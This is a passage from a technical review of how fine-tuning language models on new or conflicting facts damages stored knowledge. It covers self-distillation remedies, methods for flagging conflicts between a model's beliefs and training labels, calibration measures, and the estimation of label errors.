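### Interference between similar facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause of the damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts, which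 the model knew less securely, fell further, from about 64% to 43%.

They then taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million facts with realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with identifiers reduced it by about 4.

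Replacing parts of the realistic names with random tokens produced intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the loss increased with the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the invented and real places before fine-tuning:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
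| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. They argue that if the model were running out of storage capacity, a million identifiers should have done much more damage, and that if it had learned a general habit of guessing, the habit would have appeared with both kinds of name. The second argument is weaker, because a model could learn to guess only when a question resembles those it trained on, and the identifiers resemble nothing else.

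Their explanation treats the model's factual memory as a single matrix $W$. Each subject has a vector $k$, its key, each answer has a vector $u$, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new subject with label $a$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For a subject the model already knows, the score of answer $y$ therefore changes by

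$$\eta\,\big[u_y^\top(u_a - \bar{u})\big]\,\big[k_{\text{new}}^\top k_{\text{old}}\big]$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

The same formula suggests that a conflict should do almost twice as much damage as a gap to similar subjects that share the old answer, and about the same damage to others. Suppose the answer vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the model confidently places a town in Italy (95%) when the label is Switzerland (5%). A training step raises Switzerland's score by 0.95 units and lowers Italy's by 0.95, in proportion to the overlap. For a similar town that really is in Italy, Italy's lead over Switzerland shrinks by 1.9 units. If the model had instead given twenty countries 5% each, the lead would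 shrink by only 1.0. The predicted difference would fit Clemente and colleagues' finding that contradictory facts cause more forgetting than new ones, but it is too small to explain the difference they saw.

Kaplan and colleagues' formal bound on total interference may not hold for conflicts. It assumes that no single answer has a high total probability across all the new subjects, which they consider plausible because the new facts are Unknown. But SLiCK's Unknown label only means that the model doesn't give the correct answer. The model could still confidently place every Unknown town in Italy, which would violate the assumption.

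A model may already favor an answer before fine-tuning, even when the subject is invented. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and then asked about people who were not in the data. The models gave confident wrong answers, although they were less confident than about people they had seen. A test that looks only at a model's answers would count this as a conflict with the label, even though the model has learned nothing about the person. Experiments with invented names therefore show that fine-tuning can damage knowledge without contradicting anything the model learned earlier, but they don't show that the model started without an answer.

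When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned models on new people, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the training data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The researchers traced the collapse mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the associations between subjects and facts. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stayed largely stable, and a tiny network without attention showed the same collapse.

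Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, give attention a larger role. They found that after Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new facts, its attention to the name of the person in a question fell, and larger declines went with more errors. Penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the errors. But on a test of real-world facts, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to the names fell further, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

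Dang and colleagues agree with Kaplan and colleagues that superficial similarity matters. After the model learned new facts through one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. Dang and colleagues also found that a small number of new facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type, such as other people's university subjects.

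A model may still store facts that it has stopped giving. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the old facts they tracked. Recall of the old facts dropped sharply. Removing the largest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts but also weakened recall of the new ones. They conclude that learning new facts shifts many old ones in a common direction, which hides them, while a slower process erodes them individually. Some of the 15-point loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured could therefore be reversible.

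### Freezing weights and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the loss. One freezes some of the weights so that training can't change them. The other, self-distillation, trains all the weights but penalizes predictions that differ from those of an earlier copy of the model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
| --- | --- | --- |
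| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no Unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the question format, and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. This method suits developers who want to teach a style or format, but it would presumably preserve the model's factual errors too. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the four kinds of attention matrix.

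Self-distillation let the model learn nearly as many new facts as ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on held-out facts fell only about 2 points from its 93% peak. Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. The best of them, LoRA, kept 83.4% of the held-out facts. Self-distillation also worked in larger models and in a more realistic test with 15,000 instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. In that test, accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. The model's responses were at least as good as with ordinary fine-tuning.

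The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda D$$

$$D = \frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the label, and $D$ is the penalty, averaged over the $T$ tokens of an example and weighted by $\lambda$. The earlier copy, or teacher, is the model frozen after one epoch of training on known facts only. At each token position $t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's probabilities $P_t$ have moved from the teacher's $Q_t$, both computed at temperature $\tau$. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

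### Self-distillation when the teacher rejects the label

The penalty applies to every training example, including the Unknown facts. If the teacher assigns high probability to an answer other than the label, the task loss pulls the model toward the label while the penalty pulls it back toward the teacher's answer.

For an answer of one token, it is possible to calculate where the two forces balance. With $\tau = 1$, the total loss is lowest when

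$$P(v) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[v=y] + \lambda\,Q(v)}{1+\lambda}$$

where $Q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is simply the average of the teacher's prediction and a prediction that gives the label 100%. The balance for $\tau = 0.5$ has no such simple formula but is easy to find numerically:

| | Teacher | Balance at $\tau = 1$ | Balance at $\tau = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
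| Conflict: label / rival | 5% / 95% | 52.5% / 47.5% | 63% / 37% |
| Gap: label / each of 19 others | 5% / 5% | 52.5% / 2.5% | 54% / 2.4% |

In both cases the label becomes the most probable answer. When the model has a gap in knowledge, the label ends up more than twenty times as probable as any alternative. In a conflict, the old answer still has a probability of more than a third, so the model would often give it when sampling. A stronger penalty could prevent the correction. At $\tau = 0.5$, the old answer remains the most probable if $\lambda$ is above about 2.

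Self-distillation should therefore correct a confident mistake only partly, although it may still keep the correction from damaging the model's knowledge of other facts. Testing with greedy decoding would not reveal the problem, because the label would be the model's most probable answer. The model might also give the label while keeping its old belief, a state that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues linked to misalignment. The method would not protect a correct belief from a false label either, since the false label would become the most probable answer in the same way.

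Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues points to the same difficulty. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens protected old facts almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. The benefit seems to come from preserving the teacher's high-probability answers, but in a conflict the most probable answer is the one the developer wants to remove. An obvious remedy is to drop the penalty for conflicting examples and keep it for the rest.

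No one seems to have tested either version directly. Kaplan and colleagues didn't separate confident mistakes from gaps among their Unknown facts, so the 93.4% they report for new facts doesn't show how well the model learned the conflicts.

Other forms of self-distillation avoid part of the problem by giving the teacher the correct answer. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the teacher's predictions therefore favor the label but leave some probability for other plausible answers. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of teacher on tasks that contradict what a model has learned, such as doing arithmetic in base nine without being told the base, or using a compass rotated by 90 degrees. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B these tasks best, but it reduced their general ability by 3 to 21 points more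 than self-distillation did.

In the base-nine task, replacing a fixed teacher with one that gradually followed the model as it learned raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 42 points and lowered its general ability by 0.6 points. This suggests that a fixed teacher, like the one Kaplan and colleagues use, may limit how much a model learns when the task contradicts its pretrained knowledge. But Zuin and colleagues' self-distillation has no separate loss on the label, and they trained the models on new rules, which might behave differently from individual facts.

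## Flagging conflicts from the model's confidence

A developer who wants to treat conflicts differently from gaps has to find them first, preferably before fine-tuning. The most direct way is to have the base model answer each training question and look for confident answers that differ from the label. Xue and colleagues turn this into a rule. They flag an example as a conflict if

$$\hat{y} \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad P(\hat{y} \mid x) > T$$

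Here $\hat{y}$ is the base model's preferred answer to the question $x$, $y$ is the label, and $T$ is a confidence threshold. To apply the rule, the developer puts each example in a form the model can answer, reads the model's probabilities, compares them with the threshold, and checks that the example is still flagged when the prompt changes.

### Turning free text into a question

The rule needs a single probability for the model's answer. Multiple-choice questions provide one, because the model can answer with a letter, which is usually one token. Xue and colleagues measured conflicts on four datasets that already had this format. A developer can convert free text to multiple choice by adding wrong options to the original response, as Xue and colleagues did when they tested fine-tuned models. In their example, the prompt is to explain deep learning, and the original response describes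 it as a machine learning method based on neural networks. The wrong options describe it as a rule-based system, a reinforcement learning method and a traditional statistical method.

Converting questions to multiple choice removes differences in how answers are worded. A model that is more likely to write "It's Paris" than "Paris" will choose the same letter for both. The conversion also makes confidence comparable across datasets with short and long answers.

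But the model can choose only among the options it is given. In the question about the president, the model gave "Donald" 94.7%, "Joe" 4.7% and "Barack" 0.6%. If the question offers only Joe Biden and Barack Obama, and their logits stay the same, Biden gets 88%. The model now seems to agree with the label, though its belief hasn't changed. A developer could largely prevent this by sampling the base model's own answers to the open question and including them among the options.

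Long responses are harder to test for conflicts. A ten-sentence response may contradict the model's knowledge on one fact and agree with it on the rest, and a question about the whole response will probably miss the conflict. To find missing knowledge, Xue and colleagues break examples into statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The same step would let a developer test for conflicts one fact at a time.

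If a language model writes the options, the developer should also shuffle them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models tend to put the correct answer in certain positions when they write multiple-choice questions. Variants of Qwen3 and DeepSeek favor B, and Gemini models favor B and C. Without shuffling, a base model with the same preference would often agree with the label because of the answer's position.

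### Choosing a threshold

Xue and colleagues call the threshold $T$ only "predefined" and don't report its value, so readers can't exactly reproduce their conflict rates of 9.3% to 15.2%. But other figures in the paper suggest that the rule was fairly selective. Before belief correction, their models scored 58.9% to 76.8% on the same four datasets. If the base models were about as accurate on the training questions, the rule flagged 36% to 40% of their wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset. On a four-option question, a threshold below 0.25 would flag every wrong answer, because the model's preferred option always has a probability of at least 0.25.

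The threshold also limits how close the label's probability can be to the preferred answer's. If the preferred answer has a probability above $T$, the label has less than $1-T$, so the preferred answer is more than $T/(1-T)$ times as probable. This lower bound is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. Below 0.5, the rule can flag near ties, such as 45% for the preferred answer and 44% for the label. A threshold of at least 0.5 therefore makes sense. A higher one will flag fewer gaps by mistake but miss more of the milder conflicts.

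Two four-option questions illustrate the difference between a conflict and an ordinary wrong answer:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of the four options | 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 |
| Probability of the label | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the label | 3.22 | 2.30 |
| Entropy (at most 1.39 nats) | 0.43 nats | 1.31 nats |
| Flagged at $T = 0.5$ | Yes | No |

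Nats are the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. The model answers both questions wrongly, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them, but only Question 1 is a conflict. In Question 2, the model assigns the label a low probability but does not clearly favor any of the other three options. Any threshold of at least 0.32 and below 0.90 separates the two questions.

An entropy limit usually flags the same questions as a confidence threshold. The two can differ when a model splits most of its probability between two wrong answers, as in the question about potassium reabsorption in the kidney. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02, with the label at 0.02, the entropy is 0.86 nats. An entropy limit of 1 nat would flag this question, but a confidence threshold of 0.5 would not. The model has no single belief to correct, but training still has to raise the label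 above two much more likely answers.

### Checking that the flag is stable

Checking the model's confidence with only one order of the options can mislead, because language models often favor an option for its letter or position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The researchers put the correct answer, heat, in each of the four positions in turn, and the model chose A every time. When A was a wrong answer, the model gave it 56% to 68% of the probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would report a conflict in three of the four orders, each time attributing a different belief to the model.

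The developer can correct for this by averaging the probabilities by content instead of by letter. They rotate the options so that each appears once in every position, then average each answer's probability over the four orders. In the radiator question, heat then comes out ahead, and no wrong answer gets more than about 30%. This takes four passes through the model instead of one. *SCOPE* (2025) mentions a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It estimates a model's bias toward each letter from 5% of the data and separates that bias from the probability the model gives to the content.

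The order of the answer options seems to matter most when a model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, in which how often answers changed under reordering correlated with the models' accuracy and uncertainty. A confident answer should therefore usually stay the same when the options are reordered, so reordering tests a flagged conflict as well as correcting for bias. The paper also cites evidence that when a model's written answer disagrees with the probabilities of the option letters, the written answer changes less under reordering.

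Zhong and colleagues use both reordering and written answers in KaFT, with $N_o = 10$ option orders and $N_r = 10$ sampled answers to each, at a temperature of 0.7. The score for a question with label $a$ is the share of answers that match it:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N_o N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_o}\sum_{k=1}^{N_r}\mathbb{1}[r_{jk} = a]$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the $k$-th answer to the $j$-th order. Zhong and colleagues call this a conflict score, although a high score means little conflict.

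To test whether the repetition was worthwhile, they scored the 10,178 training questions of MedQA, a medical exam dataset, in several ways. For each scoring method, they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on the lowest-scoring quarter of the questions. The more this training damaged the model, the better they judged the method to be at detecting conflicts.

| How they chose the quarter | Average accuracy on six medical tests after training |
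| --- | --- |
| At random | 54.4% |
| One greedy answer per question | 49.0% |
| Several sampled answers, original option order | 39.0% |
| Greedy answers, ten option orders | 30.2% |
| Sampled answers, ten option orders | 27.2% |

Changing the option order helped more than sampling repeatedly. Part of the benefit arises because a single greedy answer is either right or wrong, so it can't rank the wrong answers among themselves. LLaMA3-8B got about 40% of the MedQA test questions wrong before fine-tuning. If it did about as badly on the training questions, the lowest quarter under the single-answer method was an arbitrary selection of its errors. Damage is an indirect measure of conflict, since training on facts that a model doesn't know may also do harm.

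Like SLiCK's, KaFT's score counts only matches with the label, so it would barely separate the two questions in the earlier table. If the order of the options made no difference, about one answer in 100 would match for Question 1 and about six for Question 2. But a developer who has already collected the 100 answers can also count the most common wrong answer, which would appear about 97 times for Question 1 and 34 times for Question 2.

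Another drawback of ranking is that the lowest-ranked quarter of the data always counts as the part with the most conflicts, even if the model's predictions match nearly every label. A fixed threshold, by contrast, can return an empty list.

### Flagging individual tokens

Diao and colleagues avoid the conversion to multiple choice by looking for "confident conflicts", the label tokens with both low probability and low entropy. In these cases, the model put most of its probability on one or a few other tokens. In their first experiment, confident conflicts were the tokens in the lowest 15% for both measures.

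This method adds little computation because fine-tuning already computes these probabilities. Exact entropy requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, but Diao and colleagues found that an approximation using only the 20 most probable tokens has a correlation of 0.999 with the exact value. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes the same rule with an adjustable percentage in place of 15%. Like KaFT's quarters, the cutoffs are relative, so a token can count as a conflict in one dataset but not in another.

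*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) associates low entropy with syntax and fixed formats, and high entropy with positions where many continuations would be valid. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that low-entropy tokens are often factual content such as nouns and numbers. Both descriptions can be true, since entropy may be as low for a closing bracket as for the name of a capital city. The token rule is therefore as likely to flag a label with an unexpected format as one with an unexpected fact.

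Formatting and wording probably account for many of the flags in Diao and colleagues' mathematics data. A larger Qwen model wrote the training responses, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The smaller models they fine-tuned could have learned some false mathematics, but they could also predict a different word or symbol from the one in a correct solution.

The rule can also miss a real conflict when the model can phrase its answer in several ways. Suppose a model's answers all name Donald Trump as president, but begin with "Donald", "The" or "It's" with a probability of about one third each. The entropy at the first token is then about 1.1 nats, so a label that begins with "Joe" would look like it fills a gap in the model's knowledge. To detect the conflict, the developer would have to sample whole answers and group them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do.

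### Comparing predictions before and after training

To explain failures after fine-tuning, Xue and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' predictions:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{SFT}})$$

The divergence reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the two sets of predictions have no overlap. The cutoff of 0.3 for a conflict is separate from the confidence threshold $T$.

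The measure is available only after training, so it can't help a developer prepare the data. It misses conflicts in which the model barely moves toward the label, and it flags some gaps as conflicts. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the label in Question 2 from 10% to 97% and leaves each of the other options with 1%. The divergence is 0.46, which is above the cutoff, although the model had no settled belief before fine-tuning.

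The divergence is more informative when combined with a flag from before fine-tuning. If the base model confidently contradicted the label and the divergence is low, fine-tuning probably did not change the model's belief.

### Training a classifier to detect conflicts

Clemente and colleagues trained standard classifiers to label statements as familiar, novel or conflicting. They passed each statement through GPT-2 small and recorded the model's activations, the values of its internal units. They also computed the gradients that training on the statement would produce, without changing any weights. They summarized the activations and gradients for each layer with simple statistics, such as the mean, minimum and quartiles, and used these as the classifiers' inputs. The best accuracy they highlight is 94.7% for the pretrained model and 99.5% for a version they had fine-tuned on 1,000 facts.

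The model's output probabilities worked about as well. The researchers used predictions for the last three tokens of each statement, where the answer usually is, and for the statement as a whole. The classifier was right 85.2% of the time for the pretrained model when it used only the probabilities of the actual tokens, which gave it four numbers per statement. Adding the 100 most probable tokens at each position and a histogram of all the probabilities raised this to 98.3%. A developer may therefore not need access to the model's internal activity.

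These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work on real training data, because the novel facts were easy to recognize. Clemente and colleagues had a GPT model rewrite existing facts with imaginary names and asked it to make the new version as different as possible. A statement about reaching the Autonomous University of Madrid became one about reaching the "Floating Academia of Zephyria" through the "Cloud Realms". Such words could reveal that a fact was novel. A classifier given only the text would have shown how much they contributed, but the researchers don't report one.

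A classifier with access to activations could also detect an unfamiliar name directly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal features of Gemma 2 2B that distinguish entities the model knows from those it doesn't. The researchers had sorted players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could correctly state attributes such as a film's director or a city's population. Detecting that the model recognizes a name doesn't establish whether it has a settled answer that contradicts the label.

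Invented names can't explain the whole result. The test on the pretrained model used 600 familiar statements and 1,000 in each of the other classes, so an accuracy of 94.7% means about 138 errors. Even if all of these errors were among the familiar and conflicting statements, the classifier sorted 91% of those statements correctly. But telling these two classes apart is the easier task, because the probability of a statement's last words is usually high if the statement is familiar and low if it contradicts what the model knows. The experiment didn't test the harder task of separating conflicts from gaps in the model's knowledge of real people and places.

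The conflicting class may also have been mixed. The researchers used only 600 familiar statements because they had found a limited number of facts that the pretrained model knew, but they used 1,000 conflicting ones. Unless some conflicting statements contradicted the same fact, at least 400 contradicted facts the model had not shown it knew, and some of those were probably gaps in its knowledge.

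### Searching the pretraining corpus

If the pretraining corpus is public, a developer can also look for text that contradicts the labels. Xue and colleagues did this for OLMo2, whose corpus, Dolma, contains 5 trillion tokens. That is too much text to compare with every label, so they narrowed the search in stages:

1. They chose keywords for each fine-tuning dataset and retrieved the 100,000 most relevant snippets from Dolma.
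2. For each fine-tuning item, they used Sentence-BERT, a model that measures similarity of meaning, to find the closest passages among those snippets.
3. They asked a GPT model whether the passages contained the same knowledge and, if so, whether they contradicted the item.

The overall conflict rate was 14.5%, and the lowest rate for any category was 10.3%, for reasoning data. Xue and colleagues also give conflict rates for the fine-tuning data aimed at each of six benchmarks. Five of the six are well below the rate for their category (4.1% for the reasoning benchmark, for example), and the paper doesn't explain why. The rates may depend heavily on which data the researchers included.

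The search can miss contradictions, because 100,000 snippets are a tiny part of the corpus. It can also find contradictions that don't reflect how the model answers. A large corpus often contains both versions of a disputed or outdated fact, and the model may favor the version in the label, or neither. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained a model on biographies that contradicted each other in one detail, then traced how it recalled both versions. Corpus search is most useful for explaining a conflict that the model's answers have already revealed. If the search finds a group of old news articles, for instance, the model's answer is probably out of date.

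### Cost and false alarms

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Typical false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence threshold | Base model's probabilities for the options | One pass per question, or four with rotated options | Preference for a letter or position, if the order is fixed; a second valid answer |
| Low token probability and entropy | Token probabilities | Very little during fine-tuning | Different wording, names or formatting; a second valid answer |
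| KaFT score | Base model's written answers | 100 answers per question | Knowledge gaps; a second valid answer |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Base and fine-tuned models' probabilities | A full fine-tuning run | Gaps that training has filled |
| Clemente and colleagues' classifier | Activations and gradients, or output probabilities | One or more passes per statement, plus labelled examples of each class | Probably gaps about familiar names |
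| Corpus search | The pretraining corpus | A searchable index and a GPT judgment for each item | Text that contradicts the label but not the model's belief |

Questions with several valid answers are difficult for all methods that rely on the model's predictions. Suppose the prompt is "Name a city in France", the label is "Lyon" and the model answers "Paris" with 95% confidence. Reordering and sampling will not remove the flag, so the developer has to check separately whether both answers can be true, by hand or with a second model. High confidence also doesn't prove that the model's answer is correct.

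Using the confidence rule to choose which questions to sample can reduce computation. For the 10,178 MedQA questions, KaFT's score requires more than a million sampled answers, whereas the confidence rule with four rotations needs about 41,000 passes that each produce one token. If the rule flags 15% of the questions, the developer can sample 100 answers for each of those, about 153,000 in total, and keep the flag only where one wrong answer dominates.

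## Deciding whether the model or the label is wrong

To judge whether the model or the label is more likely to be wrong in a flagged disagreement, a developer first needs to estimate how often the model's confident answers are wrong and how often the labels are wrong.

### How accurate are confident answers?

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

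$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Here $B_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 92%, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 65%. The gaps are 3 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points.

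A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. Flags come only from confident answers, so the right-hand end of the diagram matters most. The ECE averages over all the bins and ignores the direction of the error, so a model with a low ECE can still be overconfident at that end.

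Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretrained models are well calibrated because of the training loss. If a model is 70% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, reducing its confidence in them would lower the loss, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they became underconfident on mathematics. A developer who uses confidence to flag conflicts should therefore have the model answer directly.

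Results on multiple-choice questions vary more. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes of model from each of three families on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | ECE, pretrained | ECE, instruction-tuned and in chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
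| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

The larger pretrained model was slightly better calibrated than the smaller one in the Llama and Qwen families but worse in the Gemma family. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted the probabilities of all four options, but the calibration errors they report seem to cover only the top answer. If all four options counted, an overconfident model that gets 58% of questions right, like the tuned Gemma 3 4B, could hardly have an error above 21 points.

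The last column matters because developers often start from a model that has already had instruction tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) found the same overconfidence on MMLU in tuned models from four families. On medical entrance exam questions, *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin et al., 2026) measured errors as high as 50.4 points for the tuned Gemma 3 4B. A developer could take the confidence from the pretrained version instead, but in *SupportCal* a typical tuned model and its pretrained version preferred different answers on 28.9% of the medical questions and 46.7% of the mathematics questions.

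There is less evidence on how calibration varies by subject, and it is inconsistent. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared average confidence with average accuracy across benchmarks for models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters. The correlation was about 0.8 for science, but −0.1 for commonsense reasoning and −0.2 for tests of word and sentence meaning. However, a model that is 20 points overconfident on every benchmark would have a correlation of 1, so these figures don't measure calibration. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 frontier models that stated their confidence in words or numbers. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects, and worst in formal reasoning and natural science.

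The same model's calibration can vary widely between tasks. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 1.6 points for GLM-4 9B on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 31.5 points on TriviaQA. Part of the difference may come from the method, because on TriviaQA they asked the model whether its own answer was correct.

Developers should therefore measure the model's accuracy on their own kind of question by checking a random sample of its confident answers against reliable sources. The sample need not be large. If 92 of 100 confident answers are right, the standard error is 2.7 points, and with 400 answers at the same accuracy it is about 1.4.

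A model that is well calibrated on average can still be confident in widespread misconceptions. Xie and colleagues explain that next-token training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training data. If nine out of ten documents that answer a question repeat the same myth, a model that matches those frequencies will be 90% confident in the myth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their calibration result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

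### What a set of flagged examples contains

Suppose a model answers 6,000 four-option questions with an average confidence of 92%, and is perfectly calibrated, so 92% of its answers are right. Suppose also that 3% of the labels are wrong, and that the model's errors and the label errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. All the answers exceed the confidence threshold, so every disagreement with a label produces a flag.

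| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Label right** | 5,354 questions, no flag | 466 questions, all flagged |
| **Label wrong** | 166 questions, all flagged | 14 questions, about 10 flagged |

In the last cell, the model and the label happen to give the same wrong option about a third of the time. The rule flags about 641 questions, of which 175 (27%) have a wrong label, compared with 3% in the whole dataset. It finds nearly all of the 180 wrong labels, but most of the labels it flags are right.

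The model is right on 92% of all the questions but only 26% of the flagged ones. Its confidence is accurate across the whole set, but its errors are concentrated among the questions where it disagrees with the label. Replacing every flagged label with the model's answer would therefore raise the number of wrong labels from 180 to 480.

For a label error rate $e$ and a model accuracy $a$, the share of flagged questions with a wrong label is

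$$S = \frac{e\left(1 - \frac{1-a}{3}\right)}{(1-e)(1-a) + e\left(1 - \frac{1-a}{3}\right)}$$

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Model 80% accurate | Model 92% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 3% | 13% | 27% | 61% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 85% |

As a rough rule, a flagged label is more likely wrong than right if the labels have a higher error rate than the model's confident answers. For a model that is 92% accurate, this means a label error rate above about 7.6%.

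If the model is overconfident, with a stated confidence of 92% but an accuracy of only 82%, the rule flags about 1,217 questions instead of 641, and the share of flagged questions with wrong labels falls from 27% to 14%.

The weakest assumption is that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Annotators and models may struggle with the same hard questions or have learned the same mistakes from the same websites. If the model shares the mistake behind half of the 180 wrong labels, flagging can find at most 90 of them. A developer can test the assumption by checking the labels on a random sample of unflagged questions. If the errors were independent, only about 5 of the 5,359 unflagged labels would be wrong, so even two or three wrong labels in a sample of 200 would suggest that the model and the labels share mistakes.

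### Label errors in real datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested whether confident disagreement finds label errors. They used four datasets in which each label states whether a short text is consistent with a source text. They ran each example through four language models with four prompts and averaged the probabilities. Two experts then reviewed every disagreement without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

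| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label wrong | Disagreements with a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

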